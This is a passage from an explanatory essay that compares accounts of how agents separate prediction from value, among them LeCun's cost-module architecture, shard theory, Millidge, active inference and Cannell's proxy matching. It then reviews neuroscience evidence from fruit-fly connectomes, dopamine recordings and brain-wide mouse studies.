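The short-term memory stores the time, the state and the intrinsic cost at each moment. In the simplest version of training, the critic takes a stored state from time τ and tries to predict the intrinsic cost that the memory holds for d steps later:

loss = (IC(state at τ + d) − TC(state at τ))²

The stored states can be imagined ones, so the critic can learn from plans the agent never carried out. LeCun also mentions more complex targets, such as a discounted total of future costs.

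In the café example, with the signs reversed because these are costs, the wet walk has a cost of 0.1, the coffee −1 and the next step of the afternoon −0.2. Suppose all weights are 1 and d is one step. On the pavement, the critic predicts the coffee, so C is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. At the counter, it predicts the afternoon, so C is −1 − 0.2 = −1.2. The total is −2.1, which counts the coffee twice, once as a forecast and once when it arrives. The usual planning recipe avoids this by adding the value estimate only after the last predicted step, which here would give −1.1. The double counting shows that LeCun's formulas are a sketch and not a specification, though an engineer could easily make the same correction to his sum.

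#### Planning and habit

Planning with the world model takes a lot of computation. LeCun gives his agent only one world-model "engine", which it configures for one complex task at a time, and he suggests that people also have just one, somewhere in the prefrontal cortex. To avoid planning every time, the agent can train a policy module to reproduce the actions that planning produced. The trained module then chooses an action directly from the perceived state, without using the world model or the cost module. Similarly, a person who once had to work out the way to a café can later walk there while thinking about something else.

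#### How separate are the parts?

LeCun requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable, because otherwise the agent's behaviour could collapse or drift. Byrnes protects the innate circuits for much the same reason. But LeCun also lets the configurator set the weights u on the drives. A drive with a weight of 0 has no effect on behaviour, even if the drive itself is immutable, so the design's safety depends partly on the configurator, which he barely describes.

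In this design, too, prediction is partly tied to value, because LeCun allows the cost gradient to flow back through the world model and perception for learning as well as planning. If that gradient changed how perception works, the agent could reduce its discomfort by failing to see a spider, which is the problem Byrnes's imaginary camper Ned had.

Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, expect the world model to learn mainly by predicting hidden parts of its input. They estimate that this supplies millions of bits of information per example, whereas reward supplies a few bits for some examples. They also explain that, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has a built-in cost function, so it can calculate the cost of an imagined state without acting and waiting for a reward.

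In Dawid and LeCun's account, changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. But the critic predicts intrinsic cost, so a robot could learn to dislike being late only if lateness tended to precede something its fixed drives already penalize, such as a person being unhappy.

When LeCun proposed this agent, no one knew how to build all of it. Four months before the paper, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) listed how to train the critic, build the configurator and use the memory as open problems. The paper supplied the loss function above for the critic. Most later engineering has gone into the predictive part, which LeCun calls a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

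### Shard theory: many influences on one decision

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner propose that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", which they call shards. Their theory doesn't start from a quantity that the agent minimises. The quotation is from *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary of their proposal by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a researcher. Suppose a man tells a joke and his friend smiles. The smile triggers reward in the man's brain, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to see the friend. After enough such events he has a friendship shard, which influences his decisions whenever friends are relevant.

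The innate part is small and consists of simple reward circuits and the brain's initial wiring. Pope and Turner, like Byrnes, assume that the cortex learns from scratch and builds its world model through prediction.

#### What reward strengthens

*Shard Theory*, an overview from the research training programme SERI MATS, explains the process with the example of a baby and a lollipop. The baby moves more or less at random until a lollipop lands on his tongue. The sugar activates an innate circuit, which has no concept of a lollipop and can't identify which of the baby's many brain processes led to the sugar. The circuit might follow a crude rule, such as strengthening every process that ran in the last 30 seconds but wasn't running just before. The strengthened processes become more likely to run again in a similar context.

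One of the strengthened processes made the baby reach for a bright red disc, and another made him kick his left leg. Kicking doesn't reliably lead to sugar, so it gains little, while reaching for red discs is rewarded repeatedly. Later the baby cries, someone brings the lollipop closer, and he reaches for it. Reward strengthens the crying and the reaching together, and the two begin to form a chain. A mature shard is a large collection of such chains.

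Shards read the world model through feature detectors, which are parts of the network that respond to things like red discs or smiling friends. The theory allows shards to share detectors or to have private ones. If all the shards share their detectors, one world model in effect feeds them all. A shard with private detectors has its own way of dividing up the world, which affects behaviour only when that shard is active.

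#### What "bidding" means

Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for plans, but there is no auctioneer. When the context activates a shard, the shard's output makes some plans more likely and others less likely, in the direction that past reward has reinforced. Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

| Shard | Café | Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | +1.5 | 0 |
| Fitness | 0 | +1.0 |
| Avoiding the angry colleague | −0.8 | 0 |
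| Total | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Suppose the probability of each plan is proportional to e raised to its total, a formula that shard theory doesn't specify. The woman then goes to the gym 57% of the time and to the café 43% of the time. If she smells coffee and the coffee shard's bid rises to 2.5, the café's total becomes 1.7 and its probability rises to 67%. According to shard theory, the influences depend on context in this way, so a person can seem to want different things at different times.

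#### Is this more than a value network?

The bottom row of the table gives one number for each plan in a given context, as a value function does. One reader of Pope and Turner's essay raised this objection, comparing shard theory to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which has one network output that suggests moves and another that estimates how good a position is. A value network already responds to context, because neural networks generally do, so the reader asked what shard theory predicts that this simpler description doesn't.

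Shard theory makes claims about which values training produces and what the agent then does to keep them. *Shard Theory* uses heroin as an example. People know that heroin would produce an enormous reward, but most avoid it because they foresee that it would strengthen a craving at the expense of everything they now care about. An agent whose goal was reward itself would have no reason to refuse the heroin. In another example, a student who dislikes her own egotism turns down a place at a prestigious law school because she thinks it would make her more egotistical.

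These examples are good evidence against the idea that people simply aim for reward, but much weaker evidence for shards. A planner with a single value function, trained on ordinary life, could also predict addiction, give it a low value and stay away. To support shards over a single value network, researchers would need to show that a trained agent contains influences they can switch on or remove one at a time, leaving the others in place.

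#### Values in the proposals themselves

In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment, Pope also argued that people's values bias which plans occur to them, as well as which plans they prefer. Someone thinking about how to get his mother out of a burning building will think of a fire crew, but not of an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would technically get her out.

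Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that habit and ease also affect which plans come to mind, and that these don't seem to be values. Pope answered that the tendencies people call their values are the ones that they and others endorse. This answer distinguishes values from habits by whether people endorse them, but it doesn't identify a difference in mechanism.

In Pope's other example, people tend to predict that if experimenters punish groups of beetles for growing too large, the beetles will evolve to restrain their own breeding. Pope says this is a mistake, and that people make it because their sense of what would be appropriate affects what they expect. If he is right, prediction and value are not fully separate in people, and neither are proposing and judging. Byrnes's theory can accommodate part of this, since past valence trains the Thought Generator. But it requires that valence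 not directly influence the world model's predictions, and the beetle example suggests that it might.

Supporters of shard theory admit that it has gaps. People get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older, sometimes long after the event and without any new punishment. An innate circuit with a crude 30-second rule can't account for this, and *Shard Theory* has no good explanation for it. The overview estimates that the attempt is "probably not going to pan out". In a course project, *Shard theory*, Bose (2024) compared the theory with psychology and neuroscience and found that it resembles conditioning but leaves out top-down influences on what people learn to value.

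### Millidge: values as concepts learned from language

Beren Millidge, a researcher with a background in neuroscience and machine learning, gives culture a much larger role. In his account, innate rewards guide people effectively when they need food, water or shelter. But many people in rich countries have met those needs for most of the day. Innate rewards then give them little guidance, so they rely on their culture to decide what to do next.

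A child learns the concept of honesty much as she learns the concept of a chair, by predicting what she will see and hear. Adults often talk about honesty, and they use the word alongside "good" and "right", so the concept becomes prominent in her world model before it has much influence on her behaviour. Praise and blame then attach value to it.

The concept can affect her behaviour in several ways. Millidge compares the prefrontal cortex to a controller that has learned to prompt a language model. When a cashier gives her too much change, she can use her world model to predict what an honest person would do, then do that, without comparing the results of several plans. The cortex also sends signals to the circuits that compute reward. These signals can correct an innate reaction, such as fear at a photograph of a snake, and let a learned concept produce reward itself. With practice, honesty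 becomes a habit of thought that can persist after her opinions change.

#### How value spreads without reward

Millidge's most distinctive claim is that values can change when only the world model learns. Suppose the world model represents each concept as a point on a plane, and a learned value module scores a concept by its first coordinate. "Freedom" is at (1, 0), so its value is 1, and "low tariffs" is at (0, 1), so its value is 0. A person then spends years hearing speeches that mention the two together. Predictive learning moves concepts that occur together closer to each other, and "low tariffs" ends up at (0.6, 0.8). Its value is now 0.6, so she likes low tariffs more than she did, although she received no reward for them and the value module hasn't changed.

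Millidge thinks this is how propaganda works, and why people's opinions on logically unrelated issues tend to correlate. He also thinks it is hard to avoid, since any agent with few rewards and an endless supply of new concepts has to generalise from one concept to its neighbours. The same thing could happen in Byrnes's theory, because the Thought Assessors take input from the cortex and would be affected if its concepts moved. So even if the predictive and value systems learn from separate signals, learning in one can change the output of the other.

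The two accounts differ most on where the love of justice comes from. Byrnes traces it to innate drives, whereas Millidge believes such values are only loosely connected to those drives and can guide behaviour independently of them. Psychopathy seems to support Byrnes's account. People with psychopathic traits grow up with the same language as everyone else and can usually explain what "cruel" means, yet the concept doesn't restrain them in the same way. This evidence isn't decisive, because their brains may also learn differently. Millidge calls his account highly speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

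### Active inference: preferences as predictions

Each account so far has one part that predicts and another that makes some predictions attractive. Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, has no separate value module. It belongs to a family of theories in which the brain's goal is to learn an internal model and use it to predict its inputs (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*). An agent can reduce its prediction errors either by revising its beliefs or by acting to change the world.

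A preference, in active inference, is a kind of prior expectation. The model of a healthy animal assigns a high probability to being warm, so being cold is surprising in a technical sense:

surprise = −ln P(outcome)

Suppose the model gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold a probability of 0.1. Being warm then has a surprise of about 0.11, and being cold about 2.30. If the woman predicts an 80% chance of being warm at the café, going there has an expected surprise of 0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 2.30, or about 0.54. If she predicts only a 30% chance of being warm in her chilly office, staying has an expected surprise of about 1.64, so she goes to the café. Full versions of the theory also favour plans that would help the agent learn, which this example leaves out.

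The 80% probability in the example is a forecast that should change if the café's heating breaks down, while the 0.9 is a preference that should not change just because she has spent a month in a cold office. If ordinary learning could revise this preference, she would come to expect the cold and stop trying to get warm. Active inference therefore still needs to protect part of the model from experience, much as Byrnes and LeCun protect an innate rule.

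Rewards can also be converted into preferred probabilities. If an outcome with reward r has a preferred probability proportional to e^r, its surprise is −r plus a constant, so the least surprising outcome is the one with the most reward. An experimenter who only watched an animal choose between known outcomes therefore could not tell which theory was right. The theories differ about where the brain stores preferences and how it learns them, so evidence to distinguish them has to come from inside the brain or from how preferences change.

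### Active predictive coding: a policy beside every predictor

Rao and colleagues favour a different extension of predictive coding. In active predictive coding, each area of the cortex computes two functions:

next state = f(state, action)

action = g(state), for the current task

The function f is a small world model, and g is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. g outputs an action, f predicts the state that would follow, and g outputs the next action from that state. This loop keeps track of the animal's surroundings while it moves, and can also run as imagination while it sits still, which makes planning possible.

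The areas form a hierarchy in which higher levels handle more abstract states and actions and adjust the networks below them. An action might be "go to the café" at the top, "cross the road" lower down, and "lift the left foot" at the bottom. The main anatomical motivation is that even the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process vision, sends signals to older movement centres in the brainstem and spinal cord. The theory has no single actor of the kind LeCun describes, because every area both makes predictions and proposes actions.

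The theory still keeps f apart from g. Rao and colleagues report that this separation made it easier for computer versions of the model to reuse their predictions in new tasks, just as a map of the streets around the café remains useful to someone who now wants to go to the gym. They criticise the usual way of training language models with human feedback because it lacks this separation. Companies first train a network to predict text and then use rewards to change the same network, which then no longer models the text faithfully. Rao and colleagues would instead give the language model separate policy networks, so that learning what to do would not alter its predictions.

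Pairing a predictor with a policy doesn't determine what makes a task worth doing. A reward function, a set of preferred outcomes or instructions from a person could each determine that. Active predictive coding is therefore an alternative to Byrnes's account of how the cortex makes plans, more than to his account of where motives come from.

### Can genes reach a learned concept?

Most of these accounts combine innate rules with learned concepts, so they face the interface problem behind Byrnes's scorecard, which is that a learned concept has no fixed place for innate wiring to connect to. Turner points out that researchers find it very hard to locate the concept of a tree even in a trained neural network, while genes have to specify their wiring before any learning begins. Turner concludes that genes can't directly build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear, and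 that the same must be true of many other human values and biases.

LeCun's robot has the same problem. One of its fixed drives might reward joy in nearby people, but joy is somewhere in a learned representation, and a formula fixed in advance can't specify where. Unlike genes, engineers can train the perception module first and then look for the concept, though its location may change if the robot keeps learning.

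Twin studies find political attitudes to be partly heritable, but this need not contradict Turner's argument, because genes could influence abstract opinions without encoding them. Mathematical ability is heritable too, though evolution is unlikely to have encoded mathematics. Genes could affect how fast different brain areas learn or how they are connected at birth, and these differences could lead to different opinions later. Pope made a similar point on AXRP, saying that the genome specifies a starting structure for the cortex but that this structure contains little information about behaviour. Turner's argument therefore rules out a direct link from the genes to a learned concept but leaves room for indirect ones, and other researchers have suggested two.

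#### Kulveit: new models grow on old ones

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argues that animals were regulating their temperature, energy and exposure to danger long before they had elaborate world models. More abstract models evolved on top of these older control systems and received bodily signals from them. In his view, evolution therefore never had to attach values to a finished cortex.

Hunger, for instance, reaches the newer model as an input it has to predict, like sights and sounds. To predict hunger well, the model needs concepts such as "skipped lunch" and "empty fridge", which become linked to the bodily signal. The genes only have to set up the signal and make the body keep it within a healthy range. This fits well with active inference, where the fixed preferences could be about bodily states while the rest of the model is learned. It is less clear whether the explanation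 extends to preferences without an obvious bodily signal, such as a preference for fair elections.

#### Cannell: match the concept to a crude detector

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-inspired AI, proposes a mechanism called proxy matching. The genes build a simple detector for something that matters, and the brain then looks for a learned concept whose activity matches the detector's. Once it finds a good match, it can use that concept in place of the detector.

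Cannell presents this as a generalisation of imprinting. A gosling has no concept of its mother when it hatches, but it has an innate tendency to follow a large moving object it sees soon afterwards. From this crude start, it learns to recognise one particular goose.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an innate face detector fires 100 times in a week, 80 times for real faces and 20 times for things like electrical sockets. A learned "face" concept is active for 80 of those firings, and no other concept is active for more than 30, so the brain links the innate response to "face". The response then also occurs for faces in profile, which the crude detector missed, and no longer occurs for sockets.

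Proxy matching can fail when the wrong concept matches best. Goslings raised by the zoologist Konrad Lorenz followed him instead of a goose because he was the first large moving object they saw. For an engineer, the quality of the innate detector therefore matters less than the range of situations in which the matching takes place. A detector that makes mistakes can still pick out the right concept, as long as no other concept fits its activity better.

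Byrnes's Thought Assessors are another indirect route. They work on much the same principle, but they learn to predict an innate signal, while Cannell's procedure finds a learned concept to replace it. This difference matters when the signal is wrong. The innate circuit keeps correcting the Thought Assessors, sometimes mistakenly. A concept that has replaced the signal can be unaffected by the circuit's errors, but it may also go uncorrected if it was the wrong concept.

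### The accounts side by side

| Account | What reads the world model | What is innate | One score or many | How the agent chooses a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Thought Assessors | The Steering Subsystem, including the reward function | Many forecasts, which an innate rule combines into one valence | Keeps or drops one thought at a time |
| LeCun | Intrinsic cost and critic | The intrinsic cost, which designers write | Many terms that add up to one energy | Searches for the actions with the lowest total cost |
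| Shard theory | Shards, through shared or private feature detectors | Simple reward circuits and initial wiring | Many influences | Active shards make plans more or less likely |
| Millidge | A learned reward model and a prefrontal planner | Basic rewards, such as those for food | A learned reward estimate, alongside habits of thought | Asks the world model what fits a goal or value, or follows a habit |
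| Active inference | No separate module | Some preferred outcomes, such as warmth | One quantity, expected surprise | Picks the plan with the least expected surprise |
| Active predictive coding | A policy network in each cortical area | A similar circuit layout across the cortex | Left open | Policies and predictors take turns, at several levels |

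## Anatomy and recordings: are prediction and value separate in the brain?

Byrnes and LeCun both describe agents in which one part predicts and another evaluates the prediction. Neuroscientists can check for pieces of this design in animal brains. A wiring map shows which cells connect to which, and a recording shows which cells become active when an animal sees a cue, moves or gets a drink, but neither directly shows what a circuit computes. A cell that fires just before a mouse turns left may be helping to choose left, preparing the muscles or receiving a copy of a decision made elsewhere. Switching cells on or off is a better test of what they do. But even a complete account of the mouse brain wouldn't show whether a machine needs the same parts, because an engineer might get the same behaviour with different ones.

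### Does the cortex start out empty?

Byrnes's theory needs innate rules that learning doesn't overwrite, and he places them outside the regions that learn from scratch. In the cortex, which is one of those regions, he assumes that genes set the learning algorithm and overall layout but that the connections start out random.

Marblestone's essay in Asterisk cites anatomical evidence from Fei Chen and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The cortex is more uniform. Marblestone reasons that a learning system needs only a generic scaffold and a learning rule, whereas a system that teaches it must have a lot of information about what matters to the species. This fits Byrnes's division, but counting cell types is an indirect test, because a region with few types could still have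 intricate innate wiring.

Byrnes also compares species by the size of the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum. It makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. He infers that flexible intelligence needs a very large learning system. That may be right, but size doesn't indicate how much innate content a region has.

Newborn animals provide a harder test. A reader of Byrnes's series pointed out that Virginia opossums are born after only 11 to 13 days of gestation, then climb into their mother's pouch and latch onto a teat. The reader doubted that simple reflexes could manage this, and the cortex has had almost no time to learn. Byrnes replied that infant rats seem to suckle normally even after surgeons remove their cortex. An animal might find a teat just by following a smell and turning at random when it hits an obstacle. The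 rat result is good evidence that suckling doesn't require a cortex, but it doesn't rule out innate content in an intact cortex.

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, by contrast, think the mind contains many specialised mechanisms that natural selection shaped for particular problems, such as detecting cheats. Their best-known evidence is a card puzzle in which people look for violations of an if-then rule. Fewer than a quarter of people usually solve it when the rule is abstract, but roughly 65–80% do when breaking the rule means taking a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. An innate cheat detector would explain this, but so would years of practice with bargains, guided by innate social drives, which is closer to what Byrnes would expect. The puzzle tests adults, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

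The neuroscientist Anthony Zador makes a more direct argument for innate wiring in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019). A colt can walk within hours and spiders hunt from birth, so he thinks most animal behaviour owes more to evolution than to clever learning. He also calculates how much the genome could specify. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each worth 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits. A brain with 10¹¹ neurons and 1,000 connections per neuron has 10¹⁴ connections, and it takes about 37 bits to name the target of each one:

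10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is roughly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Zador concludes that genes must encode compact wiring rules, and that evolution has selected rules that produce circuits that need little further learning.

Byrnes can accept the calculation and attribute the colt's walking to the brainstem and spinal cord. The disagreement is about how much useful content the wiring rules put into the cortex. The reader who brought up the opossum suggested a middle position, in which a predictor starts with a crude innate setting and improves through learning. Byrnes doubts that any part of the brain works this way. He adds that if it did, "learning from scratch" would be wrong, but little else in his theory would change, because nearly all the information in the adult network would still come from learning. This is mostly convincing, but if some cortical cells had a reliable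 meaning from birth, genes could connect to them directly, and the brain wouldn't need a scorecard for those concepts. The assumption that innate rules are protected from learning doesn't depend on this dispute, since a brain could have both protected rules in the hypothalamus and some innate content in the cortex.

### A mapped set of learned predictors in the fruit fly

The best-mapped example of anything like Byrnes's predictors is in the mushroom body, the fruit fly's learning centre. Li, Lindsey and colleagues (2020), in *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function*, traced its connections in electron-microscope images. On each side of the brain, about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells represent what the fly senses, mainly odours. A Kenyon cell receives input from about six neurons on average and fires only when several of them are active together,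 so any one odour activates only a small percentage of the cells.

The Kenyon cells' fibres run through 15 compartments. In each compartment, dopamine neurons deliver a teaching signal and output neurons carry the result to the rest of the brain. If a Kenyon cell is active around the time dopamine arrives, its connection to that compartment's output neurons generally weakens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an odour drives an output neuron for avoidance with a strength of 10. The fly finds sugar while it smells the odour, dopamine reaches the output neuron's compartment, and the strength falls to 4. The next time the fly smells the odour, it is less likely to avoid it.

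The fly's mushroom body closely resembles Byrnes's short-term predictor, with Kenyon cells supplying the context and dopamine neurons acting as the supervisor. Its compartments receive different teaching signals, some related to reward or punishment and others to novelty, and they store different information about the same events. What the Kenyon cells represent reaches the rest of the brain mainly through 34 types of output neuron. This supports the idea that a brain can condense a rich learned code into a fixed set of scores.

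However, Li and colleagues also found in the same map that 14 of the 34 types are "atypical", meaning they have branches outside the compartments, which collect other information. In one type, 50–69% of the input connections are outside. Byrnes has acknowledged that the predictors could do better than chance from birth if these inputs serve as context, but he isn't sure that they do, and he would bet against a similar arrangement in people. At least five atypical types also connect directly to neurons that run down to the fly's motor centres. A learned output can therefore influence movement without first going through a separate innate circuit that combines it with other scores, which is the Steering Subsystem's role in Byrnes's theory.

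Output neurons also send many connections back to the dopamine neurons, so what the fly has learned can affect its teaching signals. This feedback may still be compatible with protected innate rules, because Byrnes's long-term predictor contains a similar loop, in which its own output is usually also its training signal. The wiring map can't show whether an innate circuit can still override the loop. *Future avenues in Drosophila mushroom body research* describes the broader problem that researchers can't yet explain how the fly's molecules, cells and circuits together control its behaviour, even with a wiring map of its whole brain.

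It is also unclear which part of the human brain the fly's mushroom body resembles. Li and colleagues compare it to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which has a very similar layout. Byrnes thinks the cerebellum contains about 300,000 short-term predictors that learn to send other brain signals a fraction of a second early. But he places the Thought Assessors mainly in and around the striatum, so this similarity is only indirect evidence for them.

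### What dopamine neurons signal

Much of the evidence for a learned value function comes from recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys, which Schultz, Dayan and Montague interpreted in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). At first, the neurons fired a burst when a monkey received an unexpected drop of juice. After the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead of the juice. If the juice didn't arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate at about the time the juice was due.

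These are the changes one would expect in δ, the temporal-difference error. The recordings are good evidence that the brain compares rewards with learned expectations, but they don't identify the circuit that produces the expectations or show how separate it is from the world model.

Later recordings showed that dopamine neurons don't all compare rewards with the same expectation. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, analysed recordings from mice that received water drops of seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, in an unpredictable order. Each neuron had a reversal point, a drop size above which it fired more than usual and below which it fired less. These points varied between neurons, as if some expected large drops and others small ones. They would have been the same if all the neurons compared the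 drop with one shared average.

Such differences can arise if neurons weigh good and bad surprises differently. Suppose a drink worth 1 arrives half the time. A predictor multiplies its positive errors by a and its negative errors by b, and it stops changing on average when the two balance:

a × 0.5 × (1 − V) = b × 0.5 × V, so V = a / (a + b)

V settles at 0.5 when a equals b, at 0.75 when a is three times b, and at 0.25 when b is three times a. If half a drink arrived every time, all three predictors would settle at 0.5. The spread of their predictions therefore distinguishes an uncertain reward from a certain one, which an average alone can't do. This adds detail to the value function but isn't evidence for or against the separation assumptions, because all of these predictors forecast reward. Byrnes's scorecard also requires forecasts of things like crying and goosebumps, which the experiment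 didn't examine.

Dopamine signals also depend on what the animal believes about its situation. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* describes a task in which mice had to learn which action went with each cue, and the rule occasionally switched. Dopamine responses to outcomes shrank as the mice improved, but responses to cues didn't grow correspondingly, although they do in simpler tasks. The researchers concluded that the dopamine prediction errors reflected how well the mice understood the task. If so, the value system uses latent variables, such as which rule currently applies, as most of the designs assume. It must also respond to bodily needs, since Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) found that dopamine release changed quickly after rats had eaten their fill of one food (*Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent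 Manner*).

#### Prediction errors or causes?

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed a different interpretation. In temporal-difference learning, an animal learns what a cue leads to. In their model, when something important happens, the animal looks back to find what tends to come before it:

retrospective link = P(cue came before, given a reward) − P(cue came before any given moment)

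Suppose a bell rings shortly before 90% of rewards, but shortly before only 20% of randomly chosen moments. The link between bell and reward is 0.7 (0.9 − 0.2), so the bell is a candidate cause of the reward. The animal then converts this link into a forecast, using how often bells and rewards occur. In this account, dopamine indicates that an event is meaningful enough for the animal to learn its causes.

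Jeong and colleagues acknowledged that many classic results fit both models, so they designed eleven tests for which the models make different predictions. They measured dopamine in mice through an optical fibre, using a sensor that glows when dopamine is present. In one test, untrained mice received drops of sugar water at random times. Simple temporal-difference models predict that the dopamine response to each drop will stay level or fall as the mouse comes to expect sugar in the test box. The response grew instead, as the causal model predicts.

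Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, replied with an experiment that gave mice extra rewards. When these came without warning, the mice's anticipatory licking and dopamine response to the original cue both decreased, but neither changed when a different cue preceded the extra rewards. A temporal-difference learner could produce this result. Unannounced rewards raise the value it assigns to waiting, so the original cue signals a smaller improvement. If the extra rewards have their own cue, the learner attributes them to that cue instead. According to the accompanying commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), the experiment reaffirmed the prediction-error account.

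*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* has since defended the causal model, pointing out that the mice may have treated the two cues as partly interchangeable. If so, every reward still followed "a cue", and the causal model would also preserve the original association. In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, which also supports the causal model, rats were given two cues that predicted different foods, and one of the foods also arrived with no cue. The rats became less responsive to that food's cue, and a causal model fitted their dopamine signals better than a standard reinforcement learning model did.

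Reward timing poses a further challenge. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn from each reward in proportion to the time between rewards. If rewards come every ten minutes instead of every minute, a mouse learns ten times as much from each, so six rewards in an hour teach it about as much as sixty. A temporal-difference learner with a fixed learning rate would learn far more from the sixty.

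The debate is unresolved, and each side can explain results that don't fit its view by changing its assumptions about how the mouse represents the task, such as whether waiting counts as a separate state or whether two cues count as one. More dopamine recordings may not settle it unless researchers commit to those assumptions in advance.

Most of Byrnes's theory could be right whichever model is correct, because in both models the animal learns forecasts that depend on reward. The causal model fits less well with the assumption that prediction is learned separately from value, because in that model dopamine helps the animal learn what causes what, which is part of a world model.

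#### Learning with no reward present

Experiments that control dopamine neurons directly give more reason to doubt that assumption. In sensory preconditioning, rats hear sound A followed by sound X, with no reward. Experimenters later pair X with food. If the rats then look for food when they hear A, they must have learned that A leads to X, a fact about the world that had no value attached at the time.

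Once rats have learned that A predicts X, they normally learn little about a new sound, C, that plays together with A, because X no longer surprises them. But when experimenters used light to activate dopamine neurons as X began, the rats learned that C leads to X. When experimenters instead used the ordinary procedure and suppressed these neurons in the moment between the two sounds, the rats did not learn the link between the sounds normally. So dopamine was helping to train a prediction that did not involve reward.

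In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented a cue after a reward, reversing the usual order. Animals trained this way learn to associate the cue with that particular reward, and they also learn that the reward is now less likely to come. Suppressing dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue abolished both kinds of learning. Control experiments showed that the cue hadn't simply become unpleasant or easy to ignore. Seitz and colleagues concluded that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal rather than a measure of value.

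These results count against a simple version of the first separation assumption, in which dopamine trains only value and some other signal trains the world model. They give less support to the worry behind that assumption, that bad experiences would distort beliefs as they did for Byrnes's imaginary camper, Ned. A burst of dopamine could help an animal learn a link faster without making it believe something more pleasant. Separate groups of dopamine neurons might also train separate targets, and activating them all together would hide the difference. To challenge Byrnes's theory more seriously, researchers would have to show that reward changes what an animal predicts, not just how quickly it learns.

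### Choice and reward across the mouse brain

If separate brain regions handled predicting and judging, their signals should appear in different places. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration that runs the same experiment in many laboratories, has looked for such signals across the brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports its recordings from 139 mice. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong one led to a burst of noise and a short wait. The 699 probes covered 279 brain areas and yielded 75,708 clearly isolated neurons.

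Signals about the patch were fairly restricted. In the first tenth of a second after it appeared, only 0.5% of neurons responded differently depending on whether it was on the left or right, once the researchers controlled for other factors. Just before the wheel moved, the activity of 4% of neurons varied with the mouse's upcoming choice. These signals were strongest in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and weaker across much of the cortex. After the outcome, the researchers could tell from activity in almost any region whether the mouse had chosen correctly.

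Meshulam and colleagues think movement probably contributed more than reward itself to the apparent reward signals seen nearly everywhere in this last result. Mice lick when water arrives, and activity in many regions rose and fell about ten times a second, in time with the licking. To separate the two effects, the team suggests recording from mice that make the same movements when they are no longer thirsty, or stimulating dopamine neurons without giving a drink.

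The map rules out the idea that a few specialised regions handle the whole task while the rest of the brain stays uninvolved. It is weaker evidence against separate modules, because researchers may be able to read a choice from a region that does nothing with it. For example, *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* reports that small groups of neurons can trigger some behaviours, yet when a fly moves, activity spreads far beyond the neurons directly involved.

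A module could also span many brain regions. Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, found that after mice had learned to report changes in an ambiguous image, sparse groups of neurons in most brain areas accumulated the evidence. Value modules could be scattered in the same way, as long as they have their own teaching signals and outputs. Byrnes expects a thought to involve practically the whole cortex and valence to affect all of it. Widespread signals therefore fit his theory, but they fit active predictive coding just as well, because in that theory every cortical area both predicts and proposes actions.

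Expectations are widespread in the brain too. In the same task, the patch appeared on one side 80% of the time for a stretch of trials, then the favoured side switched without warning. On trials where the patch was invisible, the mice still chose correctly 58.7% of the time, so they had some idea which side was favoured. Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, found traces of this expectation in 73 of 242 regions before the patch appeared. These included the primary visual cortex and the part of the thalamus that sends it visual signals.

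This experiment can't separate a prediction about the world from a judgement of value, because "the patch will be on the left" and "the left-hand response will earn water" go together in the task. An apparent effect of learned expectations on early vision could therefore reflect either one.

Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, separated them better. Mice judged whether a tone was high or low, and the researchers varied which correct answer earned a larger reward. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex combined the expected reward with the choice. From activity in the auditory cortex, the researchers could tell which tone the mouse had heard, regardless of which answer had the larger reward. This supports the first separation assumption in one simple case, because the expected reward didn't seem to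 distort the record of the sound. But a tone is far simpler than a plan, and a trained mouse may not need to imagine anything to answer.

### Rats at a fork

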